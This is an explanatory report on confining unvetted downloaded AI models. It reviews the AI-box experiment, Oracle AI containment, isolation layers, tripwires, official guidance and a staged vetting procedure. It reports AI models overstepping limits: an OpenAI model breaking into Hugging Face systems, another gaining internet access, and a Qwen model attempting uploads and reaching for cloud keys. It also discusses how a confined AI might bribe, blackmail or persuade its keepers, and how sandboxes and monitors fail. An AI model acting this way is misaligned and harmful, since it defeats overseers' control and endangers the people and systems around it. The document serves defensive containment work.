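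The way a model talks to people can also do harm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which flattery from an AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. The experiment involved 1,400 American adults, some of whom had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI. Developers can produce a flattering model by accident, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

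There is less evidence for longer periods. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their dependence on AI from 5 to 20. The average rose from 6.01 to 6.87 in just over a year, while both their positive and negative feelings about AI weakened. This is a small rise from a low level, and the general growth in AI use might explain it.

The risk also depends on what people use a model for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that users might be giving up their own judgement or control. It found this potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but minimal potential in those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Someone who uses an unvetted model only for programming therefore faces little risk of this kind, though the code it writes can still do harm.

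### The AI that talks to its keeper

According to an older argument, no amount of isolation can contain a sufficiently intelligent AI, because it will persuade a person to release it. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested a version of this in 2002 with a role-playing game. He played an AI sealed in a computer, and another person played its *gatekeeper*. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the AI won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily let it out. Yudkowsky agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the AI lost.

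Both gatekeepers let the AI out, the second after about four hours. Nobody else knows why, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky (2002) explained on a mailing list that readers would otherwise read the transcript and decide they wouldn't have been convinced. That is a reasonable worry, but the secrecy also means nobody can check whether the same arguments would work on a person guarding a real system. Yudkowsky's own page describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". In three later games for larger sums, Yudkowsky won once and lost twice. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that Tuxedage played two games to find out whether an earlier win was luck, and lost both.

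The rules that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game favour the AI in some ways. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, decides alone, and must accept that a cure for cancer works if the AI claims to have one. A real keeper could leave the room, consult colleagues or test the cure. But the rules also prevent the person playing the AI from offering any real reward, which a real AI might be able to do. The two wins are evidence against the claim that text alone could never persuade a determined person, but they give little indication of how often it would.

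In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine the idea more formally. They review ways to control an *Oracle AI*, which acts on the world only by answering questions. An Oracle might bribe or blackmail its keepers, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose effects eventually lead to its release. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They are concerned with a system far more intelligent than people, and they see no strong reason to think human intelligence is an upper limit.

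### A program from an unknown civilisation

The most extreme case of an unknown source is a message from space. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, imagine receiving a long message that offers a galactic library in the form of an AI. A cautious government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. They argue that even this would not be safe, in four steps:

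1. People can't decode a complex message by hand, so they have to run it on a computer, and it may contain harmful code.
2. They gain nothing from the AI unless they talk to it.
3. The AI can find an offer that one of its keepers will accept. It might ask for 10% more computing power in return for a cancer cure, or speak privately to a guard whose daughter is dying.
4. If there is some chance of escape in every period, the AI will escape eventually.

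Step 1 is sound for a complex message, though people could print plain text or simple pictures. It matters less for a downloaded language model, because the model's weights only produce scores for possible words and the recipient can rebuild the file without any harmful code.

Step 2 leaves out how much choice the keepers have about which answers to act on. They can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but building a device they don't understand would require a lot of trust. Talking to the AI still gives it an opportunity to influence them.

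Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, and it depends on how capable the sender is assumed to be. Hippke and Learned claim that even well-designed boxes are useless, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, whom they cite as evidence, do not go that far. A civilisation that has never met humans would also have to design a program that could learn human language and weaknesses from whatever its keepers told it. Perhaps a vastly superior civilisation could do this, but nobody has evidence either way.

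A downloaded model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with far more knowledge of people than the alien program would. But researchers can measure how persuasive such models are. The tested models beat expert humans by 4 to 6 points out of 100, mainly by writing more and faster. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted in 2025 that training with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points, though changes in later training could add more. These experiments measured shifts in opinion among people with little at stake. They did not test whether a model could make someone break a firm resolution, so they can't rule that out for current models or stronger ones.

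A model doesn't need exceptional ability to do harm if its user already trusts it. The attack with the two Mir2k models, for example, only required the user to copy and run a command. For an ordinary user, running a command that a model suggests is the nearest equivalent to letting the AI out.

Step 4 is true only under certain conditions. If the chance of escape is p in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n years is

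1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of escape stays at 1% a year, the total risk is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a hundred, and it keeps approaching certainty. But the keepers could end the experiment after a year, which would leave the risk at 1%. Or, if they learned from experience and halved the chance of escape each year, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

Hippke and Learned show that nobody could guarantee the safety of a complex message from space, but they consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read such messages. The balance is different for an unvetted model. Recipients of a message from space would have no other source for what it offered, but someone with an unvetted model can usually get a comparable one from an established developer.

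## How can an unvetted model be confined?

Someone who uses an unvetted model can confine it by limiting what it can read, change and contact. Rescorla describes current best practice for agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Confinement doesn't depend on knowing whether the model is safe, so it also gives some protection against a backdoor or hidden objective that every test missed.

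The weights only produce scores for words, so the software around them needs to be confined, including the program that loads the model, any code that came with the download, an agent's tools, and any code the model writes that somebody then runs. A firm can run the model in one isolated environment and the agent's commands in another, with only text passing between them. The commands then usually need no access to the graphics processor, which is one of the harder parts to isolate.

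### Four layers of isolation

In the table, the host is the real computer on which everything runs.

| Layer | What it blocks | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted user account | Access to other users' private files and to system settings | Operating system, network and graphics driver | A few minutes of setup |
| Container | Access to files and programs that the owner hasn't shared with it | The core of the operating system, and usually the graphics driver | Some setup, little loss of speed |
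| Virtual machine | Direct access to the host's operating system and files | The physical hardware and the program that divides it up | Reserved memory, and often a second graphics card |
| Separate computer without a network | All contact over a network | Only the drives that people carry between the machines | Another computer, and slower work |

If a firm runs the model under a new account that can't open the staff's folders, malicious code in the download normally can't open them either. But the code can still use the machine's network connection and read any file that other users have left open to everyone.

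A *container* gives a group of programs their own view of the computer, with only the folders and connections the owner chooses to share. It starts in seconds, but all the containers on a machine use the host's kernel, the central part of its operating system, so a serious flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a related method in which the operating system disables most of its functions for a program before any risky code runs.

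Programs in a container normally reach the graphics processor through the host's own driver. Babcock and colleagues saw considerable risk in this because graphics drivers are very complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, also warns about the drivers and firmware (software stored in the device itself) of AI chips.

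A recipient can avoid the graphics processor by running a small model on the ordinary processor, but this is slow. The computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory for every token. If a model takes up 4 gigabytes and the computer's memory delivers 60 gigabytes a second, the model can produce at most 15 tokens a second. A graphics card with memory ten times as fast could produce up to 150.

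A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware between the virtual machine and the host. Malicious code that took over the virtual machine would still need another flaw, for instance in the hypervisor, to reach the host. The owner can assign a whole graphics card to the virtual machine, which then uses its own driver instead of the host's. The host can't use the card while it is assigned, and any change to the card's firmware could remain after the host gets the card back.

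A separate computer with no network connection shares the least with the owner's other systems. The owner has to carry every file and software update to it by hand, and any file brought back on a drive could be harmful. Babcock and colleagues note that disconnecting a machine doesn't protect the tests running on it, the software that monitors them, or the hardware. Malicious code could falsify a test result or remain in the firmware, so the computer shouldn't be used for ordinary office work afterward.

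No single layer is completely reliable. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws in the previous two years. They recommend combining different kinds of isolation, so that a program has to defeat an inner layer before it can reach the next one. If a container and a virtual machine each failed independently against 1% of attacks, both would fail against 0.01%. In practice, the failures may not be independent. For example, an administrator who shares the same folder through both layers creates an opening in both.

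Inconvenience is also a security problem. Babcock and colleagues worried that a researcher who ran into a limitation would break something important to get around it. A container that staff keep using may protect a firm better than a disconnected computer they abandon after a week.

### Connections and credentials

The brand of sandbox usually matters less than whether programs inside it can make outgoing connections and whether it contains any *credentials*, meaning passwords, access keys and anything else that proves a program's right to use a service.

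Suppose one firm runs a model in an excellent virtual machine with open internet access and a key to the firm's cloud storage, while another firm uses an ordinary container with no outgoing connections and no keys. Malicious code in the first firm's virtual machine can use the key to copy everything in the cloud storage and send it away without escaping the virtual machine. In the second firm's container, the same code would find no key, and it would have to escape the container before it could send anything out.

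The attacks on users of Hugging Face mostly depended on one or both of these. Without a connection, the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could not have fetched its password-stealing program, and the fake Llama model could not have sent out the keys it collected. Cohere's sandbox blocked the Qwen model's upload even though nobody had anticipated it.

If the work needs a network connection, the owner can block everything except a short list of addresses, but none of them should be able to receive stolen data. The fake Llama model posted the data it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firm that allowed all traffic to that site would have let the data through. It is safer to download what the model needs beforehand and then disconnect.

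Blocking the internet isn't enough if the sandbox can still reach the firm's other computers. In Cohere's tests, for example, Qwen tried to contact a source of temporary cloud keys that isn't on the public internet. OpenAI has changed its network so that an attacker who compromises one job or supporting service doesn't automatically gain wider access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It has also removed some shared services and reduced *standing privileges*, which are permissions that remain in force when nobody is using them.

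The best way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the model's environment. An agent that has to read one project's code can work on a copy, so it doesn't need a key to all of the firm's code. If a task requires a key, the firm can issue one that gives read-only access to a single service and expires the same day.

Even with these limits, malicious code can delete or encrypt whatever is inside the sandbox, so the sandbox should hold only copies.

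### What isolation cannot stop

A sandbox controls what programs do, but it doesn't protect a person who reads the model's answers. False medical advice can harm someone who believes it, even if the model ran on a disconnected computer in a locked room. The persuasion experiments needed only a text conversation, which the owner of a confined model wants to allow.

Code also leaves the sandbox when somebody uses it elsewhere. A developer might ask a confined model for a login page and publish the result on the company's website. If the page has a flaw, attackers can exploit it on the public site, where the model's isolation doesn't apply. The same is true of spreadsheets, scripts and configuration files, and of the command that the two Mir2k models gave their users to run.

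### Reviewing what comes out

The published remedies start with treating the model's output as untrusted. For code, this means reviewing it as if a stranger had sent it and running it first in its own sandbox. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxing for jobs that execute code written by a model. According to Campus Technology, the requirement also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. A program that only displays a file may therefore need isolation too.

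Code review reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model contributes 500 pieces of code in a year, one in 50 has a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. Two of the ten flaws would still reach the product. Automatic scanning may add little, since the code scanner in Hirundo's test missed nearly all the vulnerable applications. A firm can reduce the harm from the remaining flaws by keeping the model away from code that handles logins, payments or personal data.

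Plain text is the safest way to display a chat reply. A program that displays every character and never opens links automatically would have revealed the hidden web addresses in the chat template experiments.

### Narrow tools and outside logs

An agent's tools determine how much of its output takes effect before anyone reads it. Rescorla notes that it is very hard to judge whether a tool that can run any command is safe. A narrower tool is easier to assess. If a coding agent only needs to check its work, the firm can give it a tool that runs one fixed set of tests on one folder.

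A person can approve each action that has outside effects, but the approval screen has to show what the program is about to do, not the model's description of it. In the earlier example of the meeting invitations, a screen listing every recipient would have exposed the extra address before the invitation went out.

Logs should record prompts, replies, tool calls and attempted connections, and the firm should store them where programs in the sandbox can't alter them. New Zealand's NCSC recommends monitoring inputs and outputs continuously, since sensitive information in a reply or an outlier could be a sign of a backdoor. Monitoring may reveal a trigger that no tester thought of, though possibly only after the backdoor has done some damage.

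Some logged events can also stop the model automatically. Babcock and colleagues call these *tripwires* and divide them into two kinds. A semantic tripwire reacts to the content of an AI's plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers, while a technical one reacts to events such as code running where it shouldn't. Technical tripwires are much easier for a recipient to build. For example, if a model's sandbox should never contact the network, any attempt to do so is a reason to stop the model. But Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms.

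### Rules for the people who talk to the model

Babcock and colleagues noted that few people need to talk to a confined AI directly, so an organisation can screen and train them carefully. They also warned that someone without technical knowledge could release an AI through an action that looks harmless, such as plugging something in. They were writing about a far more capable AI, but people using an ordinary downloaded model can make similar mistakes, such as pasting a command into the wrong window.

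A firm could turn this into a few rules:

- Nobody runs a command or opens a file from the model outside the sandbox until a second person has checked it.
- Nobody types passwords, customer records or unpublished plans into the conversation.
- The person who talks to the model can't widen its access. Any request for a new tool or connection goes to a colleague who hasn't read the conversation and judges it by what the work requires.
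- Nobody makes a decision that would be hard to reverse on the model's word alone.

The third rule separates the person the model might persuade from the person who could grant its requests. Yudkowsky's game lacked this protection because the gatekeeper decided alone.

### What official guidance asks for

Babcock and colleagues, writing before most companies had a language model to confine, planned for an AI with at least human-level abilities. They sorted precautions by how much inconvenience developers would accept. *Light containment* uses convenient tools such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. *Medium containment* is somewhat less convenient, and might involve having an outside system supervise the AI in real time or keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. *Heavy containment* is meant for a superintelligent AI, and might allow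 it to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, shuffled so that it can't use their order to send a message. Babcock and colleagues expected competing developers to reject heavy containment because they would fall behind. They saw containment as a way to test an AI while making it safe, not as a permanent solution.

Current official guidance covers the risks that companies already face and stays mostly at the light end of that scale. The most relevant document is the supply chain guidance that New Zealand's NCSC distributes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Seven partner agencies took part, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the British, Canadian and Japanese cyber security authorities.

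The agencies tell organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted and to prefer reputable providers. Organisations should test each new version of a model before approving it and keep a registry of approved versions. Software should have only the permissions it needs. The agencies also recommend separating the hardware from other parts of the network, accepting only signed drivers and firmware, and checking the software that starts the machine.

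The agencies recommend quarantining outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, but oddly their advice on models has no matching step. Datasets and model files can both carry code, so the same quarantine makes sense for both. The agencies also list pruning and fine-tuning as ways to reduce poisoning, though these often make the model perform somewhat worse. In experiments with both methods, some backdoors still worked afterwards, so an organisation shouldn't relax its other limits after using them. The agencies are more cautious about security tools, whose effectiveness they say can be hard to verify.

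The NSA's earlier advice on deployment, from April 2024, covers boundaries in more detail. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reports that the agency advises organisations to protect the boundary between an AI system and the rest of their computers, and to look for blind spots in that protection. The agency also recommends *Zero Trust*, the principle that being inside an organisation's network is not enough to give a program access.

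The joint guidance uses the work of NIST, the American standards agency, mainly for a shared vocabulary. It matches most of the risks it describes to entries in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poor or biased data has no entry because nobody intends it as an attack. The taxonomy can help a customer ask a supplier precise questions, but matching a risk to an entry doesn't confine the model.

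The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is broader, covering five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. According to AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a copy in a collection of policy documents, the first principle is to raise awareness of AI threats, and an organisation's security training has to include them. The government did not design the code for academics who build and test AI systems only for research. Those researchers should still take the same precautions, because opening a malicious model is as dangerous for them as for a company, although the exclusion is sensible for rules about products.

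Neither the joint guidance nor the British code explains how to build a particular sandbox, so each organisation has to decide how much isolation a model needs. That depends partly on how capable the model is.

### OpenAI's incidents and safeguards

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access.

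These incidents matter to people who confine other models because OpenAI had far more money and expertise for isolation than most recipients will ever have. Most downloaded models are much less capable, and the more likely danger with them is code that a person wrote in advance. But some open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, already have considerable hacking skills. An agent built on such a model needs stronger isolation than a small chat model.

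OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November it described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises. The company says it can't yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring while a model is still in research.

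During research, frontier models train without internet access behind three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the cluster cuts it off from the internet. OpenAI continually tests these barriers with teams of its strongest models. It also monitors everything its frontier models produce. If the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they automatically alert security staff and stop the job.

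The September incident shows why the automatic stop is useful. The monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

A system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. Output also stops if the system itself fails. An agent writing 100 tokens a second could still produce another 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, and OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

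Once employees begin to use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on tests of the model's behaviour, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring for data leaving the company. Before public release, it adds more tests, including outside tests for its most capable models. A safety review has to approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to a new stage, 日本時事新聞 reports.

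A small firm can't build most of these controls, but it can follow the same order. It can start the model with no connections, add access one step at a time, and keep a way to stop the model that doesn't depend on the model's own software, such as the power switch if the model runs on a separate computer.

### From download to limited use

Suppose a developer at a twelve-person firm that makes booking software for dentists wants to try a coding model with eight billion weights from an anonymous account. Early users say it is unusually good at an old programming language the firm still depends on. The firm could take the following steps, and stop after any of them without having put customer data at risk.

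1. **Look for an alternative.** The developer gives a few typical tasks to models from established developers. *Stop if* one of them does the work well enough, since the anonymous model would then add risk for little benefit.

2. **Record the origin.** The developer notes the account, the date, the hash of every file and the parent model named on the model card, then checks any signature and compares the weights with that parent's. *Stop if* the name imitates a known company's, or if the weights don't match the claimed parent.

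3. **Quarantine the files.** The developer downloads them to a spare computer that holds no company data or credentials, and runs file scanners on them. *Stop if* a scanner finds malware, or if the model works only after the user runs the uploader's script or allows its custom code.

4. **Rebuild the model.** The firm keeps the weights in a clean file, reads the chat template and replaces it with the parent developer's version. It records the new hash. *Stop if* the original template contains a hidden instruction or a condition that reacts to certain words in the user's message.

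5. **Load it without a network.** The model runs in a container inside a virtual machine on the spare computer. The developer first loads a trusted model in the same way, to learn which files and connections the loading software normally tries to use. *Stop if* the anonymous model's run produces any attempt that the trusted model's did not.

6. **Test it.** Two developers give both models the same few hundred tasks. The prompts include the firm's real folder names, its customers' names with invented details, and future dates. They also run a backdoor scanner. *Stop if* the scanner finds a phrase that changes the model's behaviour, or if the code gets worse when only the customer's name changes.

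7. **Try it in chat only.** For a month, the two developers ask for code and review every answer as an outsider's work. They keep a count of serious flaws, and do the same for the trusted model. *Stop if* the anonymous model does clearly worse. With 12 flaws in 100 answers against 5 in 100, chance could still explain the gap, but the firm doesn't need proof to give up a model it can do without.

8. **Add one tool.** The model may now run a fixed set of tests on a copy of one project, still without a network or credentials, while the firm logs every call outside the sandbox. *Stop if* the model tries to read unrelated files, contact an address or use a tool for something nobody asked for.

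9. **Approve a limited use.** The firm enters the exact hash in its registry, with permission to draft code for that one old system. The permission excludes logins, payments and patient records, and expires after six months. *Stop if* the original repository disappears for security reasons or reviewers find a suspicious flaw. If anyone fine-tunes or compresses the model, or changes its template, the firm treats the result as a new model and goes back to the tests.
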